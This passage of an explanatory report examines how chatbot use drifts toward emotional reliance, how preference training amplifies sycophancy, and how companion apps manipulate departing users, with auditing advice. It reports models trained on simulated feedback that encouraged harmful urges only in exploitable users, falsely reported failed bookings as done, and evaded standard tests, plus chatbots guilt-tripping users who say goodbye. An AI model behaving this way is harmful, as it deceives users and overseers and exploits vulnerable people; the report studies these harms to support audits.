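Phang and colleagues came closest to doing this at scale. They followed their power users for up to three months. For each person and each classifier, they calculated the fraction of each day's conversations that triggered the classifier, then fitted a straight line to those daily fractions. A rising line meant the person's conversations were becoming more emotional in that respect. Among people with at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or falling, but a small group had rising lines.

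This counts against the idea that heavy use generally turns emotional. But people entered the study only once they were among the day's heaviest voice users, so anyone whose use had turned emotional before then would start high and show a flat line. It was also impossible to tell from the logs why some users' lines rose. The chatbot's behaviour might have drawn them in, or something might have happened in their lives.

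What a person uses a chatbot for can also change within one conversation. Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the person had not sought it. The company did not report how often this happened.

People who have formed relationships with chatbots often describe a similar path. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members who discuss their AI partners. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from its first nine months and had a language model label each one. Only 16.7% of the posts said how the relationship had begun. In 10.2% of all posts it began unintentionally, and in 6.5% the person had gone looking for it. Practical tasks were the starting point in 6.6% of all posts, with entertainment and curiosity behind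 most of the other unintended cases. (The paper's overview credits the whole 10.2% to practical use, but its detailed breakdown supports only the 6.6%.)

About six in ten of the posts that explained how a relationship began described an accident, and about four in ten described a relationship that grew out of practical use. One member described working with a chatbot for months on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry before any romance. General-purpose assistants were the most common partners. ChatGPT or another OpenAI system was the partner in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Those two shares may be low because users of the apps gather elsewhere, since Replika has its own Reddit community.

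These posts may overstate how often relationships with chatbots begin by accident. Pataranutaporn and colleagues observe that members introducing a partner repeatedly stress that they never sought one, often while insisting that they are not lonely or desperate. Outsiders mock the community, which makes it easier to say that the relationship just happened. The labels are also uncertain, because a second language model given the same task agreed only moderately with the first. The biggest gap is that nobody knows how many people used a chatbot for the same practical tasks and never became attached, so the posts can show that a relationship may begin this way but not how likely that is.

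The community's posts were mostly favourable. About a quarter (25.4%) described a clear net benefit to the person's life and 3.0% a net harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency. Some members credited a chatbot with getting them through a crisis. But these proportions come from popular posts in a supportive forum, where people who regret the relationship have little reason to stay. Counting posts in AI companion communities on Reddit is also a poor way to count relationships with chatbots. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) had language models code 5,504 posts from eight such communities and found that only 45% concerned the poster's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured the language of relationships and attachment.

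### One year with 114 people

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed people for much longer and did not choose them for being attached. Its participants came from a summer 2024 experiment in which 149 American adults either used AI as they normally would or spent at least ten minutes a day for five weeks discussing social and emotional matters with an assigned chatbot. A year later, 114 of them answered a follow-up survey.

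At the end of the experiment, participants rated four kinds of motive for using AI: to escape stress or problems, to relieve loneliness, to be entertained, and to get information or learn. Suh and colleagues call the last kind instrumental. In the follow-up, participants answered ten items on problematic use, adapted from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, and reported how often they used AI and what for. The two items on emotional use were about using AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties".

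Every kind of motive predicted problematic use a year later, after adjustment for age, education and mental health. People who scored one standard deviation higher on motivation overall scored about 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale of problematic use. For instrumental motivation alone, the difference was 0.20 points.

Suh and colleagues then used mediation analysis to examine what might explain this association. People one standard deviation higher in motivation were 0.58 standard deviations higher in emotional use at the follow-up. Among people with equal motivation, those one standard deviation higher in emotional use were 0.55 standard deviations higher in problematic use. Multiplying these two figures gives the indirect effect through emotional use, 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.44). The same calculation for frequency of use gives 0.33 × 0.29, or 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16).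 Emotional use therefore accounted for about three times as much of the association as frequency did. When the analysis included emotional use, frequency and the other purposes together, emotional use still had the largest indirect effect and frequency still had a small one.

Instrumental motivation had an indirect effect of 0.28 through emotional use and 0.12 through frequency, with almost no direct effect once emotional use was in the model. Suh and colleagues conclude that practical intentions do not protect people, and that the risk lies in a drift towards emotional use.

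This goes beyond their data. They asked about the purpose of use only at the follow-up, so they could not observe whether anyone's purpose changed, and they say that confirming a shift would take repeated measurements. Someone who used a chatbot to manage their feelings in 2025 may already have been doing so in 2024. They also didn't measure problematic use at the start, so some participants may already have had the problem that their motives were said to predict.

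The same survey measured emotional use and problematic use, so it can't show which came first. Seeking comfort from a chatbot could lead people to lose control of their use, but losing control could just as easily lead them to seek comfort from it. The two measures may also overlap. The original scale covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it "to manage my feelings", so part of the strong link between the measures could come from asking nearly the same question twice.

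The term "instrumental" also needs careful interpretation, because a high score for instrumental motives didn't rule out other motives. More than a third of participants gave instrumental motives the highest possible score, and people with strong instrumental motives tended to have somewhat stronger social ones too. When Suh and colleagues put all four kinds of motive into one model, none stood out from the rest. The study therefore gives little information about people whose *only* interest in a chatbot is practical.

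Finally, the sample was small, and only seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale. The people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition. The findings therefore come mostly from people without a problem and may not hold for people in serious difficulty.

However, the participants who were told to talk to a chatbot about their feelings for five weeks showed no reliable difference in problematic use a year later from those who were not. Five weeks is short, and the groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. But if emotional use by itself reliably led to problematic use, we might expect to see some difference. Why a person turns to the chatbot, and what else they have to turn to, may matter more than whether they discuss feelings with it.

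Despite these weaknesses, the study gives developers a good reason to track what people use a chatbot for as well as how often they use it. Most companies already count sessions and minutes, but in these data frequency was a weaker signal than purpose.

### Following the same users

Detecting drift involves some loss of privacy for users. Anthropic's 2025 study protected users by not analysing them individually, but the company acknowledges that it could therefore hardly study emotional dependency. Phang and colleagues compromised by linking classifier results to internal account identifiers without storing the conversations.

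The homework company could do the same, but it should start on each pupil's first day. If it waits until a pupil is a heavy user, it will miss the gradual change that led to the heavy use. It could label each message by purpose, keep only the labels and dates, and compare the first week with the sixth. It could also briefly survey pupils in both weeks about what they want from the app, since logs rarely reveal motives.

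The labels would have to apply to messages or short stretches of conversation. Tomas starts each night's conversation with ten minutes of algebra, so a classifier that labels whole conversations by how they begin would label all six weeks as schoolwork and miss anything else he used the app for.

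## Checking whether training has rewarded flattery and attachment

Usage records can show that Tomas has moved from algebra to his parents' separation, but not whether the chatbot led him to change topics. One possible cause is how the developer trained the model. Preference training strengthens whatever raters like, and raters like some behaviours that do users no good. One is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Another is relationship-seeking behaviour, which means building a social bond with users, for example by simulating emotion or claiming to have had experiences. Enough of either can make a model over-compelling, so that users spend more time with it or become more attached to it than their own purpose requires.

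### How training turns a mild preference into a habit

Suppose Ines tells the chatbot that a friend forgot her birthday, and asks whether the friend is selfish. The model could give a flattering reply, that the friend clearly is, or a candid one, that people forget dates for all sorts of reasons. Developers collect many such pairs and ask raters which reply they prefer. They then train a separate reward model, which gives every reply a score, r, and adjust it until differences in score predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

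P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal scores give 50%, and a large difference gives a figure close to 0% or 100%. If the flattering reply scores 0.4 above the candid one, raters prefer flattery about 60% of the time (sigmoid(0.4) ≈ 0.599), which is a mild preference.

In the next step, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. A chatbot that pursued the score without limit might end up writing nonsense that the reward model happens to like, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution that balances score against penalty:

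trained probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

The exponential arises because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the factor by which training changes each reply's probability. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so that logarithm must equal r/β plus a constant. The constant cancels when we compare two replies to the same message, so training multiplies the odds of flattery against candour by exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

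With a gap of 0.4 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(4), or about 55. A model that wrote one flattering reply for every ten candid ones before training would write about five and a half for every candid one after it, so 85% of its replies would be flattering. With β = 1, the factor would be only 1.5, and a model that started out evenly split would flatter 60% of the time, just as often as the raters chose flattery. A smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference, so the 40% of choices that favoured candour have little effect on the chatbot's behaviour.

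The factor of 55 is only an illustration, because real training only approximates this formula and a reply's score also depends on its accuracy, length and other qualities. Some developers also skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a chatbot directly on the raters' choices, using a method derived from the same formula. An auditor then has no reward model to inspect, but can recover a reply's implied score by dividing its trained probability by its starting probability, taking the logarithm and multiplying by β. This score is off by a constant that is the same for every reply to a given message, so it can still be used to compare two replies to that message.

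Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process increases flattery. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known kind of preference training.) Flattery increases when replies that agree with a user's false belief have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than replies that correct it. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) The increase also depends on the starting model, and is small if that model almost never agrees with false claims.

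They then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made flattery more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

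So these rewards favoured the truth on most questions and flattery on a large minority. But the questions all had right answers. Raters may lean further towards agreement on questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether Ines's friend is selfish.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer the agreeing reply because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but it would be a problem for any company that trains on its users' thumbs-up clicks.

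### Rewards taken from users' behaviour

Companies like user feedback because it costs them almost nothing. An early public example comes from Chai, an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) stated openly in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that they wanted to optimise engagement. They trained their reward model on what users did after each reply. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking and bad if the conversation ended soon afterwards. In another, it counted as bad if the user pressed the button for a different reply.

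The chatbot wrote four drafts for each turn, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself was not retrained, but selecting drafts this way can still change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal. If one draft in five is clingy and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest, users will see a clingy reply 59% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of four drafts is clingy.

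Conversations grew by up to 70% in Chai's tests. A 30-day trial compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split among users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo. People with very long sessions had fewer of them, and people with very many sessions had shorter ones. That finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that "engagement" covers at least two targets. A company can truthfully say it doesn't train for time spent and still train for daily return. Irvine and colleagues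 didn't measure users' wellbeing or whether anyone wanted to use the app less.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) retrained a small model that already had safety training. The model talked to users played by other language models, which gave it something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on these ratings over several rounds. In one setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage the urge. In another, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

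The researchers then made only some users in the therapy-like setting exploitable. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent and did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with everyone else. We would expect this from the formula, because each score belongs to a reply in a particular conversation, so training can make flattery more likely for one kind of user and less likely for another.

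Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but hardly made it less harmful to exploitable users. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

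The researchers simulated these users and decided how they would rate. The study therefore shows what training would do if such people existed and gave such ratings, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which seems right given the 2% result. They also note that paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it.

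### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, user feedback helped make ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

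For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.0 above. If thumbs make up a tenth of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.17 lower overall, and with β = 0.1 training cuts its odds to about a fifth of what they were. If the thumbs share rises to three tenths and both signals stay the same, the flattering reply scores 0.09 higher, and training multiplies its odds by about 2.5.

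The resulting model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had run several kinds of check before release:

- Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model.
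- Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.
- Research on emotional reliance was under way inside the company but had not become part of the release process.

OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check because it partly used the same thumbs-up clicks that the new reward had trained the model to earn.

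The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a return to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. It promised to let personality problems block a release, to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. This was use drift across the whole user base, and OpenAI had not yet adapted its testing to it.

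In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users later regret, but it may not help with attachment, because someone who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for months.

### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

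The best evidence on how flattery affects users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

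In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half to a version that disapproved. People in the first group felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Among the letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those from the disapproval group contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those from the endorsement group.

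Both versions took a side, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, the chatbot had only the participant's account, and some participants may well have been in the right. The paper's title mentions dependence, but the experiments measured what people said, after a single conversation, about returning, which is not the same as emotional overreliance. The results do show why raters and users would reward a flattering model, which is the first step in the process described above.

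In another experiment, 804 people read replies to written dilemmas, some in a friendly, human-like style and some in a neutral, machine-like one. The content of the replies affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the style had no significant effect on either.

### Warm training and wrong answers

That experiment held the content of the advice fixed, so its result doesn't show that warmth is harmless. Training a model to sound warmer can change what it tells people. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warm models factual and medical questions, and tested whether the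 models would promote conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. Almost all the warm models did as well as before on two common tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

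To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals, and one improved. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but the comparison makes it unlikely that retraining alone made the warm models less accurate. One explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and a model trained on human writing learns the two habits together.

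This study trained models to imitate warm examples and used no reward, so a developer can produce a sycophantic model even if its reward signal is sound. A system prompt can have a similar effect. In an earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) told two models to be warm without retraining them. The effect was weaker and less consistent, but when users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. The homework company gives a similar instruction, "be warm and encouraging," and Tomas is often sad when he writes.

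In a 2026 study of roughly 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, Anthropic used a classifier to flag replies in which Claude gave way too easily, overpraised an idea or told people what they wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In these, Claude typically agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

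Pressure from users seems to be part of the cause. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and sycophancy was twice as common when they did (18% versus 9%). Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude judged how well they followed Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic then had its newest models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

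Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement. The halving was also measured on a deliberately hard test, so it doesn't mean that the 25% seen in ordinary use fell to 12 or 13%. Replacing human raters with a model that applies written principles removes the rater's wish to be agreed with, but the result then depends on how well that model judges. Here, the judge came from the same family as the model it was judging.

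### The case for warmth and approval

None of this shows that chatbots should be cold. When Ines failed her test and called herself stupid, a kind reply was probably right, and it could also be truthful. A model can also be too ready to disagree. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more. Given older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Haiku corrected course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. But users sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive, and the company had reduced this tendency in Opus. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent "by default", so training might still achieve both.

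Users' immediate approval is also often a good guide. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Chai's trial, rewarding replies that users did not ask to replace brought more people back than rewarding replies that kept them talking. Some of those people probably returned because the chatbot had become better at what they wanted from it. For most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models scored the correction higher.

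Critics often say that companies build chatbots to hook people, and Vecchione and colleagues partly blame chatbot design for users' reliance. Cheng and colleagues make the narrower claim that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy. Direct evidence of intent is rarer, though Irvine and colleagues openly set out to maximise engagement for an entertainment app. The GPT-4o episode looks more like a misjudged signal, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although the main account of it is the company's own. The mathematics of training is the same whatever the developers intended. A regulator trying to establish intent should look for internal documents that show which numbers a team had to raise and what it did when it learned of side effects.

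### Auditing a reward signal

An auditor can begin by asking for a list of every signal used in the reward, with its weight, its source and the date of any change. The list should include anything used to choose between drafts after training, as at Chai. The weights matter because a signal that is harmless at a low weight can change the model's behaviour at a higher one, as the GPT-4o update showed.

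The most informative test is to score pairs of replies that differ in one respect. For Tomas's homework app, the pairs might be:

- a reply that blames his mother for the separation, and one that points out he has described only one side of it
- "I missed you today", and "Welcome back"
- a reply near midnight that ends with another personal question, and one that suggests he get some sleep
- a reply that tells him he can always talk to the app, and one that asks whether he could ring the aunt he mentioned

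The auditor needs many versions of each pair, of similar length, and should take the opening messages from real use where privacy allows. Some of these messages should express sadness or a false belief, because the warm models did worst on those. The auditor also needs β, because the effect of a gap in score depends on it. With β = 0.1, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7.

Training can reward flattery even when flattering replies score lower on average. Suppose ten flattering replies are equally likely before training. Nine score 0.4 above the candid reply and one, which is grotesque, scores 3.9 below it, so their average is slightly below the candid reply's score. Training with β = 0.1 would nearly eliminate the grotesque reply and multiply the odds of each of the other nine, relative to the candid reply, by about 55. The auditor should therefore compare the highest-scoring replies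 of each kind as well as the averages.

Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward favours flattery, the smallest sufficient correction is to subtract a fixed penalty from replies that agree with a false belief. In the birthday example, the penalty would be 0.4 if we treat the belief that the friend is selfish as false. Detecting agreement reliably is difficult because a model under training will exploit the detector's errors.

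The auditor should then repeat the test with the same message, but change the conversation or the app's memory to suggest that the user is lonely, easily led or already dependent on the chatbot. If the gap in favour of flattery grows for these users, training on this reward may lead the model to treat them differently, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Averaging the results over all users would probably hide this difference.

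An auditor should find out whether the raters judged replies to their own messages, what instructions they had and how they worked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long spells of stressful work could shift what raters prefer. If a whole team works under the same strain, its members may make similar errors, so collecting more ratings won't cancel them out and agreement between raters could be mistaken for quality. This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no evidence that it has affected any particular model. An auditor can easily test it by having rested raters judge a sample again.

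Scores on chosen pairs can't reveal every side effect. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on truthful arguments about harmless topics. The model then argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of tests, up from 23%, without any instruction to persuade. The surest way to find out what a signal does is to train two copies of a model, one with the signal and one without, and compare their behavior. If that is too expensive, an auditor can have the existing model write sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts for each message, keep the draft from each set that the reward model scores highest, and check whether flattery becomes more common as the number of drafts grows.

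Finally, the evidence for releasing a model has to include a measure that was not part of the reward. If thumbs-up clicks went into the reward, a rise in those clicks during a trial shows only that the training worked. The company could instead ask a sample of users a week later whether they acted on the advice and how it turned out, or have people who haven't seen the ratings read the conversations.

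## Checking the product for features that prolong use

A model trained on a sound reward can still end up in a product that is hard to leave. The company that builds the app chooses the character and its voice, what the app remembers, when it sends messages and what costs extra. Designers call such a choice a *dark pattern* if it deceives or manipulates people in ways that may undermine their autonomy or wellbeing. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) reviewed hundreds of published lists of dark patterns and kept 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. They include unintended patterns because a model can learn manipulative behavior that no designer asked for. But they describe the effects on users as hypothetical, so their list is more useful to an auditor for deciding what to check than for deciding what to change.

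Whether a feature is too compelling depends on what the user came for, which the auditor usually has to guess. The exception is when a user says they are leaving, and some of the best experiments study that moment.

### Replies to a user who says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 common parting phrases, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These phrases appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 11.8% with a companion from an earlier experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and the share passed 50% among some of the longest, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to respond to a goodbye.

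The researchers also tested how six popular companion apps respond to a user's goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's next reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people coded them.

The reply tried to hold the user in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish never did this. (The paper's abstract gives 43% and calls the farewells real, but the counts for each app support the lower figure, and the farewells came from the researchers' script.)

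To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send one of three farewells. Jessie gave either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
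|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Hurt by being left | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | A complaint about not getting an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | A hint at "one more thing" to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Jessie grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
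| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |
| None | A wish for a calm and peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. All five tactics in the experiment kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did.

The paper's headline, that these replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, is easy to misread because it compares 3.6 messages with about a quarter of a message. The most effective tactic, the hint, kept people chatting for 82 extra seconds, and the most common tactic added 27. The hint appeared in only about 6% of the five apps' replies. It also practically requires another turn, since people who are told there is one more thing will ask what it is.

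Participants also rated how they had felt right after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, but not the extra time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained a significant part of the effect. Two of the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Some reassured Jessie on their way out, and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them, but a dashboard that counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

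In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on much of a bond with the chatbot. In a third, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 74 for the grabbed arm, 70 for the plea, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the hint. The difference between the last two was not reliable. A company that waits for complaints may therefore remove the tactics that put users off but keep the hint, which works best.

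These experiments measured whether adults stayed for a few more minutes, not whether staying harmed them, so they can't show what a nightly plea would do to Tomas over six weeks. The test of the apps is also limited because, on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and some users probably pick a possessive character because they enjoy the drama. The researchers also don't know whether the companies wrote these replies into a prompt, trained for them or got them by accident. Flourish's record suggests that a companion can work without such replies, although finding none in 200 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

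Buttons and menus can work the same way. The app Cute AI asks departing users to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*. Neuroscience News quotes a Character.AI message that warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

### Persona, voice and claims of feeling

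A plea not to leave makes sense only from a character that seems to have feelings, so the auditor should check how readily the chatbot presents itself as having them. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for this and other manipulative behaviour. They gave each model 660 prompts, some written by hand and the rest generated from those examples. Three of the 14 models then judged the replies in six categories. Four of the categories either have little to do with prolonging use or belong with sycophancy: favouring the developer's products, agreeing with false beliefs, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it.

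The other two are directly relevant. Replies suggested that the chatbot was a person, or something other than a chatbot, in 35% of cases, ranging from 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Mixtral 8x7B. Replies tried to foster a friendship, labelled "user retention" in the test, in 77% of cases, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

The second figure needs careful interpretation because the prompts invite behaviour that the test penalises. In one example, a user has had an awful day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". A reply that is merely kind might count as an attempt at retention. The judging models agreed with human raters on 81–88% of the replies in this category, so the label is fairly consistent, but both could be mistaking kindness for manipulation. Kran and colleagues also tested single replies without the system prompts that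 real products use, and had no users whose behaviour they could measure. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models behave. The range of scores is more instructive. The same questions led one model to pose as a person 1% of the time and another 76% of the time, so developers clearly have some control over this behaviour.

The experiment with Jessie shows that a chatbot's claim to have feelings can delay people who are about to leave, but only by about 26 seconds, and it annoyed many of them. The evidence is weaker for other points in a conversation. Klein's meta-analysis found only small average effects of human-like cues, and the friendly style that Cheng and colleagues tested did not change how right people felt they were.

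The evidence on voice is mixed. *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot by voice or text. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. Long voice use, however, was associated with less socialising and more problematic use. Adjusting for time is a problem in this kind of audit because it would hide any harm that voice causes by keeping people talking.

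### Memory, messages and money

Memory makes a chatbot more useful and harder to give up. If Ines moved to another assistant, she would have to explain her friends, her course and her bad autumn all over again. Users can also form a strong bond with a chatbot, and Replika users described something like grief when the company removed a feature. Joshi and colleagues worry mainly about what companies do with this intimate data. An auditor should also check whether the app brings up shared memories when someone tries to leave, as Character.AI's deletion message did. A homework app serves its purpose when it remembers that Tomas finds fractions hard, but not when it responds to his cancellation by reminding him of everything he has confided.

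In a 2025 paper that Iyer also summarises, Shen and Yoon compared the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika, with earlier research on addiction. They identified four patterns that might be addictive: unpredictable replies, text that appears gradually, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable replies.

Shen and Yoon compare a chatbot's *unpredictable replies* to a slot machine. The same request may bring a dull answer or a delightful one, and uncertainty about a reward tends to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. Five of the eight chatbots displayed their answers word by word and two faded them in. Shen and Yoon liken this to a slot machine's graphics because it signals that a reward is coming. This is plausible, but they inspected screens and did not measure anyone's dopamine or behaviour. Both features also have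 innocent explanations, since language models normally choose their words with some randomness, and gradual text lets people start reading sooner or stop a bad answer. An auditor should be more suspicious of unpredictability that someone added on purpose, such as a surprise gift from a character after a random number of messages.

*Unprompted messages* work more simply, because they can start a session the user had not planned. Shen and Yoon point to companion apps such as Character.AI, whose characters can start conversations and email users. They suggest that people may take such a message as a sign that the chatbot cares about them. Wording and timing matter. "Your algebra test is tomorrow", sent to Tomas at four in the afternoon, supports what he installed the app for, unlike "I've been thinking about you" sent at eleven at night.

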